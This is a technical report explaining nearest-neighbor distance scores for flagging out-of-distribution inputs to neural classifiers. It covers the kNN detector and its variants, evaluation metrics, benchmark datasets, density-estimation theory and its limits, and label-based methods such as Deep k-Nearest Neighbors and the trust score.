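# Nearest-neighbor distance scores for flagging unfamiliar inputs

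## What a nearest-neighbor distance score measures

A nearest-neighbor distance score measures how unfamiliar an input is to a trained neural network. The network turns the input into a list of numbers, its embedding, and the score is the distance from that embedding to the k-th closest embedding stored from the training data. A large distance means the training data contained few examples that the network represents similarly. People usually use the score to decide when a classifier should abstain.

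Classifiers need such a score because they cannot abstain on their own. A network trained on ten kinds of object produces ten class scores, called logits, which the softmax function converts into ten probabilities that add up to one. That leaves no probability for "none of these", so the network assigns a photograph of a house number to whichever of the ten classes scores highest, sometimes with high confidence. In an example from *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020), a network trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles had a top probability of 1.0 for one of those photographs and 0.99 for a house number. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports that a classifier of handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91% on random noise.

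### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

Researchers call familiar inputs in-distribution (ID) and unfamiliar ones out-of-distribution (OOD). In image classification, the distinction usually depends on the label. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark covering some 40 detection methods, counts an image as OOD when its true class is not among the training classes. For a classifier of animals and vehicles, a photograph of an apple is OOD, but a blurry photograph of a dog is ID, however unusual its pixels, because "dog" is one of the training classes.

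Unfamiliar inputs also differ in how hard they are to tell from familiar ones. *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the same benchmark, reserves "near-OOD" for datasets that differ from the training data only in what the images depict. For example, a pickup truck is a near-OOD input for a classifier whose classes include "automobile" and "truck" but not "pickup truck". Far-OOD datasets also come from an obviously different domain, such as handwritten digits when the training data is color photographs.

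### The procedure

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) applied nearest-neighbor distances, which were already used in anomaly detection, to the embeddings of deep classifiers. Their method is called the kNN detector.

1. Run every training input through the encoder, the part of the network that produces the embedding, and keep the vector from the penultimate layer, just before the class scores. In their experiments this vector has 512 numbers for the smaller network and 2,048 for the larger one.
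2. Divide each vector by its own Euclidean length, so that only its direction remains. This is feature normalization. Familiar inputs tend to have longer embeddings, which would otherwise inflate the distances between them.
3. Store the normalized vectors. This memory bank needs building only once, after training.
4. At test time, embed and normalize the new input in the same way, giving a vector z.
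5. Compute the Euclidean distance from z to every stored vector, sort the distances from smallest to largest, and read off the k-th. This is the k-th neighbor distance, r_k.
6. Flag the input as unfamiliar if r_k exceeds a threshold.

The threshold is set using only familiar data, so nobody has to guess what unfamiliar inputs will look like. A typical choice is the value of r_k that 95% of familiar inputs stay below. The inputs used to set it should not be in the memory bank, because each one's nearest neighbor would be itself, at distance zero. With this threshold, the detector wrongly flags about 5% of familiar inputs. If one input in a thousand is unfamiliar, it will flag about fifty familiar inputs for every unfamiliar one, even if it catches every unfamiliar one.

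Sun and colleagues write the score as −r_k, so higher means more familiar, while Zhang and colleagues define scores so that higher means more unfamiliar. The choice of sign doesn't change which inputs are flagged, but anyone copying a threshold or formula from one work to another has to check it.

The six steps don't use class labels, which affect the score only indirectly, through the encoder's training. The only number left to choose is k, the number of training points that must lie nearby for an input to pass as familiar. Sun and colleagues set k to 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet, the three image datasets described below.

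### A five-point example

Suppose the embeddings have just two dimensions, so that after normalization they all lie on a circle of radius one and an angle describes each of them completely. The memory bank holds five vectors, at 0, 5, 10, 20 and 90 degrees. Two unit vectors separated by an angle θ lie at a Euclidean distance of 2 sin(θ/2). For two queries, at 8 and at 50 degrees, the distances are:

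| Stored vector | Distance from the query at 8° | Distance from the query at 50° |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.14 | 0.85 |
| 5° | 0.05 | 0.77 |
| 10° | 0.03 | 0.68 |
| 20° | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| 90° | 1.31 | 0.68 |

With k = 2, the query at 8 degrees has its closest neighbor at 10 degrees and its second closest at 5 degrees, so r_2 is about 0.05. The query at 50 degrees has its closest neighbor at 20 degrees, and the vectors at 10 and 90 degrees tie for second closest, so r_2 is about 0.68. A threshold of 0.2 flags only the query at 50 degrees.

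The query at 50 degrees lies between stored vectors. The five stored vectors have an average direction of 25 degrees, and the query is closer to that average than the stored vector at 90 degrees is. The detector still flags the query because r_k depends only on whether training points are close by.

### Variants under one name

Papers use "kNN" for several slightly different scores. The most common alternative replaces the k-th distance with the mean of the k smallest distances. In the example, this gives about 0.04 and 0.60, and the same threshold still works. Sun and colleagues compared the two scores on ImageNet, using the best k for each, and found that they performed about equally well on average across four unfamiliar datasets. They prefer the k-th distance because it has a cleaner theoretical interpretation.

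Other papers measure cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) uses the cosine distance to the k-th neighbor. *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances* (2026) scores embeddings of software code by averaging the cosine distance over k neighbors, with k ranging from 1 to 100. For normalized vectors, cosine distance is half the squared Euclidean distance, so switching between them changes the scale of the k-th-neighbor score but not how it ranks inputs. The threshold of 0.2 in the example becomes 0.02. *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* (2026) treats the two distances as equivalent for averaged scores as well. They are only nearly equivalent there, because averaging squared distances gives more weight to the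 farthest of the k neighbors, which can reverse the ranking of two inputs with close scores. The same paper also tries a version that searches only among training examples of the class the network predicts.

Dropping the normalization is a bigger change. *Catalyst* (2026) defines kNN as the mean Euclidean distance to k neighbors, without normalization, but cites the same method. Two results labeled "kNN" may therefore come from detectors that rank the same inputs quite differently.

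### FPR95 and AUROC

Researchers mostly report two measures of how well a score separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs. FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector accepts as familiar when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones, so lower is better. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input is scored as less familiar than a randomly chosen familiar one. It does not depend on a threshold, and it ranges from 50% for chance to 100% for perfect separation.

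FPR95 has two definitions that are easy to confuse. The one just given counts familiar inputs as the positives, as Sun and colleagues and Liu and colleagues do. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, and Zhang and colleagues count unfamiliar inputs as the positives. FPR95 then means the share of familiar inputs that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of unfamiliar ones.

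The two versions of FPR95 can differ widely for the same detector on the same data. Suppose 90% of the unfamiliar inputs in a test lie well away from all familiar ones, while the other 10% get scores just like those of familiar inputs. With familiar inputs as positives, the threshold lets through nearly all of that hard 10% and no other unfamiliar inputs, so FPR95 is just under 10%. With unfamiliar inputs as positives, the detector has to catch half of the hard group to reach 95%. The threshold then falls in the middle of the familiar scores and half of all familiar inputs are flagged, so FPR95 is 50%. AUROC is 95% either way because, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out, swapping the positive class doesn't change it.

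Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, complained that papers cite one another while switching between the two versions without saying so, and proposed separate names for them. However, *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) still uses plain "FPR@TPR95", with familiar inputs as positives. Unless noted otherwise, FPR95 below means the share of unfamiliar inputs accepted.

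### Rival scores

Three other scores serve as the standard comparisons for the kNN detector.

- Maximum softmax probability, from Hendrycks and Gimpel, is the probability of the network's top class. A low value suggests an unfamiliar input.
- The energy score, from Liu and colleagues, is −log Σ exp(f_i), where the f_i are the logits and the temperature, a scaling constant, is one. A high value suggests an unfamiliar input. The two images with top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99 had energies of −11.19 and −7.11, a much clearer gap.
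- The Mahalanobis distance score, from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, is the distance from the embedding to the closest class mean, rescaled by one covariance matrix that all classes share.

Lee and colleagues report the share of unfamiliar inputs caught when the detector accepts 95% of familiar ones, which is 100% minus FPR95. Their best figure of 90.9% for a CIFAR-100 network, tested on photographs of scenes, corresponds to an FPR95 of 9.1%.

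### The image datasets

Most of the evidence on these detectors comes from three collections of labeled images. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images at the same size, but in 100 classes that don't overlap with CIFAR-10's. ImageNet-1K, usually called "ImageNet", has about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes.

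For a CIFAR-10 classifier, Zhang and colleagues use CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced 200-class version of ImageNet, as near-OOD data. Their far-OOD data are handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN), surface patterns (Textures) and scenes (Places365). For a CIFAR-100 classifier, CIFAR-10 replaces CIFAR-100 in the near-OOD data. They removed 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images and 1,305 Places365 images that overlapped with the training classes, because a detector that correctly accepted a familiar object would otherwise have been marked wrong.

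ImageNet's thousand classes are too varied for a clean split by meaning, so Zhang and colleagues sorted its comparison datasets by how difficult they were for existing detectors. The near group contains SSB-hard, drawn from 980 other categories of the full ImageNet collection, and NINCO, a hand-picked set of 5,879 images. The far group contains iNaturalist (plants and animals), Textures and OpenImage-O, a varied set of photographs. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) keeps this grouping. Because the datasets were sorted by difficulty, lower scores on ImageNet's near group are partly a result of the sorting, and are weaker evidence about resemblance than the same gap on CIFAR would be.

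Sun and colleagues ran their main comparisons before it became common to divide out-of-distribution (OOD) datasets into near-OOD and far-OOD. They tested networks trained on CIFAR with Textures, SVHN, Places365 and two further scene datasets, and networks trained on ImageNet with iNaturalist, Textures and two scene datasets. Most of these test datasets would now count as far-OOD.

### Far from the training data, or from somewhere else?

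The kNN detector measures how far an input's embedding lies from the training embeddings, but the detection task is to determine whether the input comes from a different distribution. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that this difference produces errors that no method of this kind can remove. For example, an encoder can learn to tell trucks from cats without keeping the details that separate a pickup from other trucks. If it gives a pickup and another truck the same embedding, r_k is the same for both, so any threshold that flags the pickup also flags the other truck.

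How poorly the score performs depends on the encoder. *MOOD* (Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) tested 15 detectors on networks that predict physical properties of materials, such as stiffness or refractive index. It divided materials by composition or crystal structure, trained on the larger group and treated the smaller as unfamiliar. The kNN detector with k = 20 had a mean AUROC of 51.2% over 264 combinations of task, network and split. The best detector, cosine similarity to the nearest training embedding, reached 53.1%. Even a linear classifier trained on the ID and OOD labels averaged only 54.3%, though it separated the groups almost perfectly in a few settings. So in some cases the embeddings contained the information but the distances did not reflect it, while in most a linear classifier could not recover it either.

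These networks predict quantities rather than classes, so their embeddings are less likely to form the tight groups that image classifiers produce, and the result does not carry over directly to CIFAR or ImageNet. The splits also set a demanding test, because they can label materials "unfamiliar" even when the networks predict them as well as familiar ones. In 111 of the 264 settings, the networks' average error was no larger on the unfamiliar materials than on the familiar ones, so a detector that accepted them would have done little harm.

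## Neighbor distance as an estimate of density

The k-th neighbor distance, r_k, is smaller where training embeddings are more crowded, so it can also be used to estimate probability density, the share of familiar inputs per unit of volume at a point in embedding space. Statisticians have estimated density from neighbor distances since the 1960s, and Sun and colleagues base their theoretical case for the kNN detector on this estimate.

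### From distance to density

A normalized embedding of m numbers lies on the surface of a sphere of radius one. That surface has m − 1 dimensions, just as the surface of a globe has two.

1. Take the patch of the surface within distance r_k of the input. It holds k of the n training embeddings, so it contains roughly a share k/n of the familiar distribution.
2. The volume of the patch is about c · r_k^(m−1), where c is a constant that depends only on m.
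3. Divide the share by the volume. The estimated density is p̂ = k / (c n r_k^(m−1)).

In the earlier five-point example, the surface is a circle, so m = 2, and the patch extends r_k to either side of the query, so c = 2. With n = 5 and k = 2, the formula reduces to p̂ = 0.2 / r_2. The query at 8 degrees, with r_2 = 0.052, has an estimated density of 3.8 per radian, and the query at 50 degrees has 0.29. The distance threshold of 0.2 corresponds to a density of 1 per radian.

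Since k, n, m and c are the same for every input, p̂ falls whenever r_k rises. Flagging inputs with r_k above a threshold is therefore the same as flagging inputs with estimated density below a matching threshold, and it doesn't require computing c. The mean of the k distances has no such exact relationship to the estimate, which is why Sun and colleagues prefer the k-th distance.

In high dimensions, the density estimates are useful only for ranking inputs. With m = 512, an input whose r_k is 1% larger than another's gets an estimated density about 160 times lower.

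The estimate also assumes that density is roughly even across the patch. Zhao and Lai (2020), in *Analysis of KNN Density Estimation*, identify that this can fail because the density varies within the patch or because the patch extends past the edge of the region where data occur. Both become more likely as r_k grows, so the estimate is least reliable in the sparse regions that a detector is meant to find.

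### Origins in statistics and data mining

Density estimation from nearby points began as a tool for classification. Loftsgaarden (1965), in *Nonparametric classification and nonparametric density function estimation*, describes how Fix and Hodges used it in 1951 to assign an observation z to one of two populations with densities f and g. If both densities are known, the best rule compares the ratio f(z)/g(z) with a constant. If they are unknown, one can estimate each by taking the share of its sample that falls in a small region around z and dividing by the region's volume. The estimate converges to the true density if the volume shrinks toward zero as the sample size n grows, but slowly enough that n times the volume goes to infinity. But the user has to choose the region's size, and a poor choice can ruin the estimate.

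The nearest-neighbor estimator instead fixes the number of points, k, and expands the region until it contains that many. The region is therefore small where data are dense and large where they are sparse. Loftsgaarden and Quesenberry (1965) introduced this estimator in *A Nonparametric Estimate of a Multivariate Density Function* and proved that it converges. They too arrived at it while working on classification.

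These statisticians had samples from both populations. An OOD detector has a sample only from the familiar one, so it can estimate f but must rely on an assumption about g. The lack of a sample from g creates problems for both Sun and colleagues' theorem and the choice of coordinates, discussed below.

Data-mining researchers later used neighbor distances to find outliers directly. Ramaswamy, Rastogi and Shim (2000) ranked the points in a dataset by the distance to their k-th neighbor, and Angiulli and Pizzuti (2002) ranked them by the sum of the distances to all k neighbors. The kNN detector likewise has two variants, one that scores an input by the distance to its k-th neighbor and one that uses the mean distance to all k neighbors.

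### Was the 2022 study the first?

Sun and colleagues call their work "the first study exploring and demonstrating the efficacy" of nearest-neighbor distance for OOD detection. Two earlier papers make this claim hard to accept as worded.

In *Deep Nearest Neighbor Anomaly Detection*, Bergman, Cohen and Hoshen (2020) ran images through a network pretrained on ImageNet, averaged the squared distances from each test embedding to its k nearest training embeddings, and flagged images whose average exceeded a threshold. In their main test on CIFAR-10, they treated each class in turn as normal and the other nine as anomalous. The average AUROC was 92.5%, compared with 90.1% for the best competing method, which learned features by predicting how images had been rotated and shifted. Sun and colleagues cite this paper but set it aside because anomaly detection looks for inputs that are abnormal relative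 to one class, whereas OOD detection also requires a classifier for many classes.

Bergman and colleagues also tested the score on familiar data with many classes, though with a generic encoder rather than a classifier trained on those classes. They counted all CIFAR-10 classes but one as normal and did not use the class labels. AUROC fell sharply to 71.7%, still ahead of the 61.7% for the one competing method they tested.

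The closer precedent is *Label Smoothed Embedding Hypothesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bahri, Jiang and colleagues, 2021), which Sun and colleagues do not cite. It defines r_k the same way, computes it on the embeddings of a multi-class classifier, and uses it for OOD detection. The method divides r_k at each of several layers by its average over the training data, then averages the results. It also trains the classifier with label smoothing, which replaces each hard class label with a mixture of that label and an even spread over all classes. This tends to pull embeddings of the same class together.

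Bahri and colleagues used small networks, and their results were uneven. With a classifier of clothing images (Fashion MNIST) tested on handwritten digits, their method had an AUROC of 99.7%, compared with 69.7% for maximum softmax probability. With a CIFAR-10 classifier tested on house numbers, its AUROC was 38.1%, well below chance, while softmax probability reached 72.5%. Sun and colleagues found that neighbor distance performs poorly on a standard classifier's raw embeddings. To address this, they normalized the features, a step the earlier method lacks.

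Sun and colleagues were therefore not the first to use the score for OOD detection with a deep classifier. They added the normalized version, evidence that it works with large modern networks, and tests at the scale of ImageNet. Work on anomaly detection has continued separately. *Quantifying Statistical Significance of Deep Nearest Neighbor Anomaly Detection via Selective Inference* (2025) applies nearest-neighbor detection to features from pretrained networks and cites Bergman and colleagues.

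### Theorem 6.1 and its premises

Sun and colleagues' main theoretical result, Theorem 6.1, is that the kNN detector makes the same decisions as an estimated Bayes rule. A Bayes rule here accepts an input if the probability that it is familiar, given its embedding, is at least a threshold β. A Bayes rule that uses the true densities performs at least as well as any other rule.

The theorem needs a model of the data the detector will meet. Its first premise is that test inputs are a mixture, with a share ε of unfamiliar inputs and a share 1 − ε of familiar ones. If p_in and p_out are the densities of the two groups, then by Bayes' theorem

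P(familiar | z) = (1 − ε) p_in(z) / [(1 − ε) p_in(z) + ε p_out(z)].

This premise is mild. Any stream of test inputs fits it for some ε, although ε may change over time.

The second premise, which is much stronger, is that unfamiliar inputs are spread evenly over the regions where familiar data are sparse and never occur elsewhere. That is, p_out equals a constant c_0 wherever p_in is below a cutoff, and zero wherever p_in is above it. Sun and colleagues justify this by the lack of prior knowledge about unfamiliar inputs.

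The theorem then replaces both densities with estimates. For p_in it uses the nearest-neighbor estimate p̂. For p_out it uses a constant ĉ_0 wherever p̂ is below the cutoff

t = βεĉ_0 / [(1 − β)(1 − ε)],

and zero elsewhere. The conclusion is that thresholding r_k at the distance corresponding to a density of t gives exactly the decisions of the Bayes rule computed from these estimates.

The match follows almost directly from how p_out is defined. Where p̂ is at least t, the estimated unfamiliar density is zero, so the estimated probability of being familiar is one and the rule accepts. Where p̂ is below t, the estimated unfamiliar density is ĉ_0. With that density, the estimated probability of being familiar reaches β only if p̂ is at least t, so the rule rejects. The cutoff in the definition of p_out is the same threshold that the theorem is meant to justify, and according to the proof,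 it "is chosen to satisfy the theorem".

The cutoff is unnecessary if unfamiliar inputs are assumed to be spread evenly over the whole sphere, with density ĉ_0. The same algebra then gives the same rule, which accepts an input if p̂ is at least t. This works because the unfamiliar density is constant, and dividing the familiar density by a constant leaves its ranking unchanged. For example, if 10% of inputs are unfamiliar and β is 0.5, the rule accepts wherever the familiar density is at least one ninth of ĉ_0.

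The result no longer holds if unfamiliar inputs cluster. Suppose a group of pickup trucks falls in a region where the familiar density is 2 and the unfamiliar density is 50, again with 10% of inputs unfamiliar. An input there has only a 26% chance of being familiar, so a Bayes rule with β = 0.5 rejects it, but a density threshold of 1 accepts it because the familiar density is 2. Near-OOD inputs are the most likely to cluster like this, and this report later covers the detector's measured failures on them.

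The theorem also doesn't guarantee accuracy. It holds for any n and k, however poor the estimate p̂, because both sides of the match use the same p̂. In practice, nobody knows ε or ĉ_0, and users set the threshold to accept 95% of familiar inputs. Connecting the detector to the true Bayes rule requires showing that p̂ is close to the true density.

### Does the density estimate converge?

Sun and colleagues give a lemma that the expected error of p̂ is o((k/n)^(1/(m−1)) + √(1/k)), meaning that the error shrinks faster than this sum as k grows and k/n falls. They refer to Zhao and Lai for the proof.

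Zhao and Lai prove a weaker result. Their Theorem 1 bounds the error by a constant times (k/n)^(1/d) + √(1/k), where d is the dimension of the space. The error need not shrink any faster than that. Even when the density is uniform around a point, they calculate that the estimate has a random error of about 1/√k of the true density, or 14% for k = 50. Their bound also applies to the total error over the whole space, whereas the lemma applies to each point.

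Theorem 1 assumes that the density is smooth and never falls below some positive minimum within the region where data occur. This excludes sparse regions, where a detector has to make its decisions. Zhao and Lai show that near the edge of the data, the largest error does not go to zero unless the edge's position is known in advance. For distributions with long tails, such as a Gaussian in ordinary space, the total error of the unmodified estimator is infinite because the estimated density falls off too slowly. Normalized embeddings avoid the infinite error because a sphere has finite area, but the underlying problem of large patches in sparse regions remains.

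The bound also weakens as the dimension grows. For CIFAR-10, with n = 50,000, k = 50 and m = 512, the first term is 0.001^(1/511), or about 0.99. The term equals 1 when k = n, so choosing the 50 nearest points out of 50,000 barely reduces it. The bound therefore guarantees almost nothing, although the unknown constant in front of the term means that 0.99 can't be read as a 99% error. The table shows how the term depends on dimension, and how many training points would reduce it to 0.5 with k fixed at 50.

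| Dimension d | (k/n)^(1/d) with n = 50,000 | Training points needed for 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25 | 1,600 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 51,200 |
| 50 | 0.87 | 6 × 10^16 |
| 511 | 0.99 | 3 × 10^155 |

Zhao and Lai also prove that, under the same assumptions, no method has a worst-case error that shrinks faster than n^(−1/(d+2)). The nearest-neighbor estimator achieves that rate with a suitable k, so switching to another density estimator would not improve the rate.

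### Two replies: intrinsic dimension and ranking

An embedding can have 512 numbers that vary in only a few independent ways, just as a curved sheet of paper is two-dimensional although it sits in a three-dimensional room. If familiar embeddings lie on such a surface, the density estimate should use the surface's own dimension, called the intrinsic dimension, rather than 512.

Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018) proved a result of this kind in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, which develops a score for whether to believe a classifier's prediction. Their procedure discards the fraction α of training points with the largest r_k and uses the rest to estimate the region where data are dense. Theorem 2 bounds the largest gap between this estimate and the true dense region. When the data lie on a smooth surface of dimension d, the bound depends on d and not on the dimension of the surrounding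 space. Theorem 3 extends this to data in which a share smaller than α is noise spread through all dimensions. The procedure can be used without knowing the surface or its dimension.

Recovering a region is closer to a detector's job than estimating density values, so this guarantee is better than the one Sun and colleagues cite. It still requires density on the surface to stay above a positive minimum, and its error bound still shrinks slowly as n grows. One term of the bound is n^(−1/(2d)), which is 0.58 for n = 50,000 and d = 10. The value of 10 is only an illustration, and if the intrinsic dimension of a classifier's embeddings were 50, the term would be 0.90.

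A detector only needs to rank points correctly by density. If every density estimate were wrong by the same factor, no decision would change. Bahri and colleagues prove that, with high probability, whenever one point's true density exceeds another's by more than a certain gap, the denser point has a smaller r_k, the distance to its kth nearest neighbor. However, the gap contains the term (k/n)^(1/d), so in high dimensions the theorem guarantees the order only of points with very different densities.

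The theorem also requires k to be at least 256 · log(2/δ)² · d · log n, where δ is the allowed probability of failure. For d = 10, n = 50,000 and δ = 5%, that is about 377,000 neighbors, more than seven times the size of the training set. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to the detector as people use it. Constants in such proofs are usually far larger than necessary, so the ranking could still be correct at k = 50.

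If an unfamiliar input's embedding is at least a distance Δ from every training embedding, its r_k is at least Δ, regardless of the dimension or the number of training points. If most familiar inputs have an r_k below Δ, the detector works even without estimating density well. This simpler argument probably explains more of the detector's success on far-OOD data than the convergence theory does, but it doesn't apply to unfamiliar inputs whose embeddings lie among the training embeddings.

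### Density depends on the coordinates

Even a perfect density estimate might not identify unfamiliar inputs. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, point out that density changes when the same data is described in different coordinates. Suppose 90% of data points are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and 10% between 1 and 2. The densities are 0.9 and 0.1. Stretching the first interval to twenty times its length, while leaving the second unchanged, makes the densities 0.045 and 0.1, so the rare points are now in the denser region. The stretching is reversible, so it loses no information about any point, but a density threshold would flag different points.

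A reversible change of coordinates divides the density at each point by the factor by which it stretches volume there. Le Lan and Dinh show that, for any data with positive density everywhere, some continuous, reversible change of coordinates gives the points almost any chosen densities, including ones that completely reverse their order. In two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can swap the densities of a normal point and an anomaly without changing the overall distribution. They argue that whether something is anomalous should not depend on the choice of coordinates, so low density alone cannot define an anomaly.

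The kNN detector measures distance in the encoder's coordinates. Multiplying one coordinate of the penultimate layer by ten and dividing the weights applied to it by ten leaves the classifier's logits the same for every input, so its predictions give no reason to prefer either scaling. But the distances between embeddings change, and so can the set of inputs that the detector flags.

A ratio of two densities avoids the problem because the stretching factor appears in both and cancels. Fix and Hodges wanted this ratio in 1951, but computing it requires a density for the unfamiliar data. Thresholding the familiar density alone amounts to assuming that the unfamiliar density is uniform. Data that are uniform in one set of coordinates are generally not uniform in another, so the second premise of Theorem 6.1 is partly an assumption about the encoder. The premise could hold for one of the two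 versions of the classifier above and fail for the other.

Le Lan and Dinh's most extreme examples use transformations built to mislead, unlike an encoder trained to separate classes. Their proofs also assume that familiar data have positive density everywhere. If unfamiliar inputs lie where familiar ones never occur, as Bahri and colleagues assume in their theory, no reversible change of coordinates can make the density of familiar data positive there. Le Lan and Dinh doubt that real datasets are so cleanly separated, since adding the slightest Gaussian noise to the images makes the density positive everywhere. Because encoders are not reversible, they can also undo a clean separation, as when the pickup in the earlier example shares an embedding with another truck.

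## Distance to neighbors and agreement among their labels

The kNN detector ignores the labels of the neighbors it finds. If the distances don't change, r_k is the same whether the 50 training images closest to a new image all show trucks or half show trucks and half show cats. Other methods find neighbors in the same way but use their labels, sometimes without using the distances. A method can use distances to check whether the training data contain anything similar to the input, and labels to check whether those similar examples support the class that the network predicts.

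The simplest label-based measure is the share of an input's nearest neighbors whose labels match the network's prediction. *NobSP* (2026) calls this neighborhood class purity. If the network predicts "truck" and six of the ten nearest training images are labeled "truck", purity is 0.6. A prediction with high softmax probability but low purity may be overconfident.

### Unfamiliar inputs and ambiguous inputs

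An input is ambiguous when more than one label is plausible, as with a handwritten digit halfway between a 4 and a 9. Such a digit can still be familiar, because the training set may contain hundreds like it, some labeled 4 and others labeled 9. Its neighbors are then close but have different labels. Adding similar examples to the training set makes an unfamiliar input familiar, but it doesn't resolve ambiguity. Researchers call uncertainty from a lack of data epistemic and uncertainty from ambiguity aleatoric.

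To show the difference, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, added ambiguous digits to MNIST, trained networks on the mixture, and used clothing images from Fashion-MNIST as unfamiliar inputs. They scored each image by the density of its embedding, estimated with one Gaussian distribution per class, and by softmax entropy, which is high when the network spreads its probability over several classes.

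In a ResNet-18 with a weight constraint meant to keep different inputs apart in embedding space, density separated clothing from digits but not ambiguous digits from clear ones. Softmax entropy separated ambiguous digits from clear ones, but its values for clothing were arbitrary, and different networks trained on the same data could give the same image a low, medium or high entropy. In two older architectures without the constraint, even the densities of digits and clothing overlapped.

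What to do with a flagged input can depend on whether it is unfamiliar or ambiguous. Labeling more examples helps with unfamiliar inputs, but it won't settle whether an ambiguous digit is a 4 or a 9.

### Deep k-Nearest Neighbors

*Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) presents a method that uses only the neighbors' labels. Despite the similar name, it computes a different quantity from the kNN detector, which was introduced four years later.

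1. Run every training input through the network and store the output of every layer, along with the input's label.
2. For a new input, find the k nearest training inputs at each layer. Searching every layer costs more than searching only the penultimate one.
3. For each candidate class, count the neighbors, across all layers, that have a different label. This count is the nonconformity of the input with that class.
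4. Compute the same count for each input in a calibration set, using its true label. These are labeled familiar inputs that played no part in training.
5. Give each candidate class a p-value, the share of calibration inputs whose count is at least as high as the new input's count for that class.
6. Predict the class with the highest p-value. That p-value is the prediction's credibility. Its confidence is one minus the second-highest p-value.

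Suppose a network has two layers and three classes, and k is 5, so each input has ten neighbors in total. The calibration set has ten inputs, with counts of 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 5 and 6. The method classifies all four new inputs in the table as cats.

| Labels of the ten neighbors | Count against "cat" | Count against "dog" | Count against "truck" | Credibility | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
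| 10 cats | 0 | 10 | 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 8 cats, 1 dog, 1 truck | 2 | 9 | 9 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| 5 cats, 4 dogs, 1 truck | 5 | 6 | 9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 4 cats, 3 dogs, 3 trucks | 6 | 7 | 7 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

For the input with eight neighbors labeled cat, three of the ten calibration inputs have a count of at least 2, so credibility is 0.3. Confidence stays high even for the input with only four neighbors labeled cat, because it depends only on how little support the runner-up class has. Papernot and McDaniel likewise found high confidence on most inputs, so they based their evaluation on credibility.

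Because credibility is calibrated, no more than about 5% of familiar test inputs should have a credibility of 5% or less, provided they come from the same distribution as the calibration set. Users can therefore set a threshold without seeing any unfamiliar inputs, as they can with r_k.

Papernot and McDaniel set k to 75 and used 750 calibration inputs for a network trained on MNIST digits and another trained on SVHN house numbers. They compared average credibility with the average softmax probability of the top class on unfamiliar inputs, which were either images from another dataset, such as notMNIST (the letters A to J in computer fonts), or the networks' own test images rotated by 45 degrees.

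| Network | Test images | Mean credibility | Mean softmax probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | NotMNIST | 6% | 33% |
| MNIST | Rotated MNIST | 9% | 31% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 15% | 52% |
| SVHN | Rotated SVHN | 18% | 33% |

Credibility is lower in every row, but the two columns are on different scales. Softmax probability was above 80% for nearly all familiar test images. Credibility spreads over a wider range by design, and its average on familiar inputs can be as low as about 50%. Both measures therefore fell a long way on unfamiliar images, and an AUROC for each would be needed to show which one better separates unfamiliar images from familiar ones. These are also early results on small networks, one of which classified only 90.6% of its own test images correctly.

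Papernot and McDaniel say their approach estimates how far an input is from the training data, but it uses distances only to select the neighbors, whose labels it then counts. Credibility was low on unfamiliar images because their neighbors had mixed labels, at least at some layers. Papernot and McDaniel acknowledge that it can be just as low for a familiar but ambiguous image. An attacker can also mislead the method by crafting an input that resembles training examples of the wrong class.

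Credibility was useful for finding labeling errors. Papernot and McDaniel looked for test images where the method gave high credibility to a class other than the recorded label. The examples they show from MNIST and SVHN have wrong or debatable labels.

### The trust score

The trust score of Jiang and colleagues uses both distances and labels. It compares the input's distance to the predicted class with its distance to the nearest other class.

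1. Apply the density filter described earlier to each class separately, discarding the share α of its examples with the largest r_k. This removes stray and mislabeled examples that could otherwise lend support to a wrong prediction.
2. Find the distance from the new input to the nearest remaining example of the predicted class.
3. Find the distance to the nearest remaining example of any other class.
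4. Divide the distance to the other class by the distance to the predicted class.

When the network predicts "truck", the trust score is 3 if the nearest truck is at distance 0.2 and the nearest example of another class is at 0.6. A score below one means another class is closer than the predicted one. Jiang and colleagues set k to 10 and chose α by cross-validation, but they skipped the filtering on their larger image datasets to save time.

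#### What the guarantee covers

Their Theorem 4 concerns agreement with the Bayes-optimal classifier, which always picks the most probable class. It assumes that if an input's distance to the dense region of one class is less than 1 − γ times its distance to that of another, the closer class is more probable. The margin γ depends on the data. With enough training data, a sufficiently high trust score then means that the network agrees with the optimal classifier, and a sufficiently low one means that it disagrees.

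For example, if γ is 0.2 and the error in estimating the dense regions is negligible, a score above 1.25 implies agreement and a score below 0.8 implies disagreement. The theorem does not determine which holds for scores in between. With limited data, estimation error widens this range.

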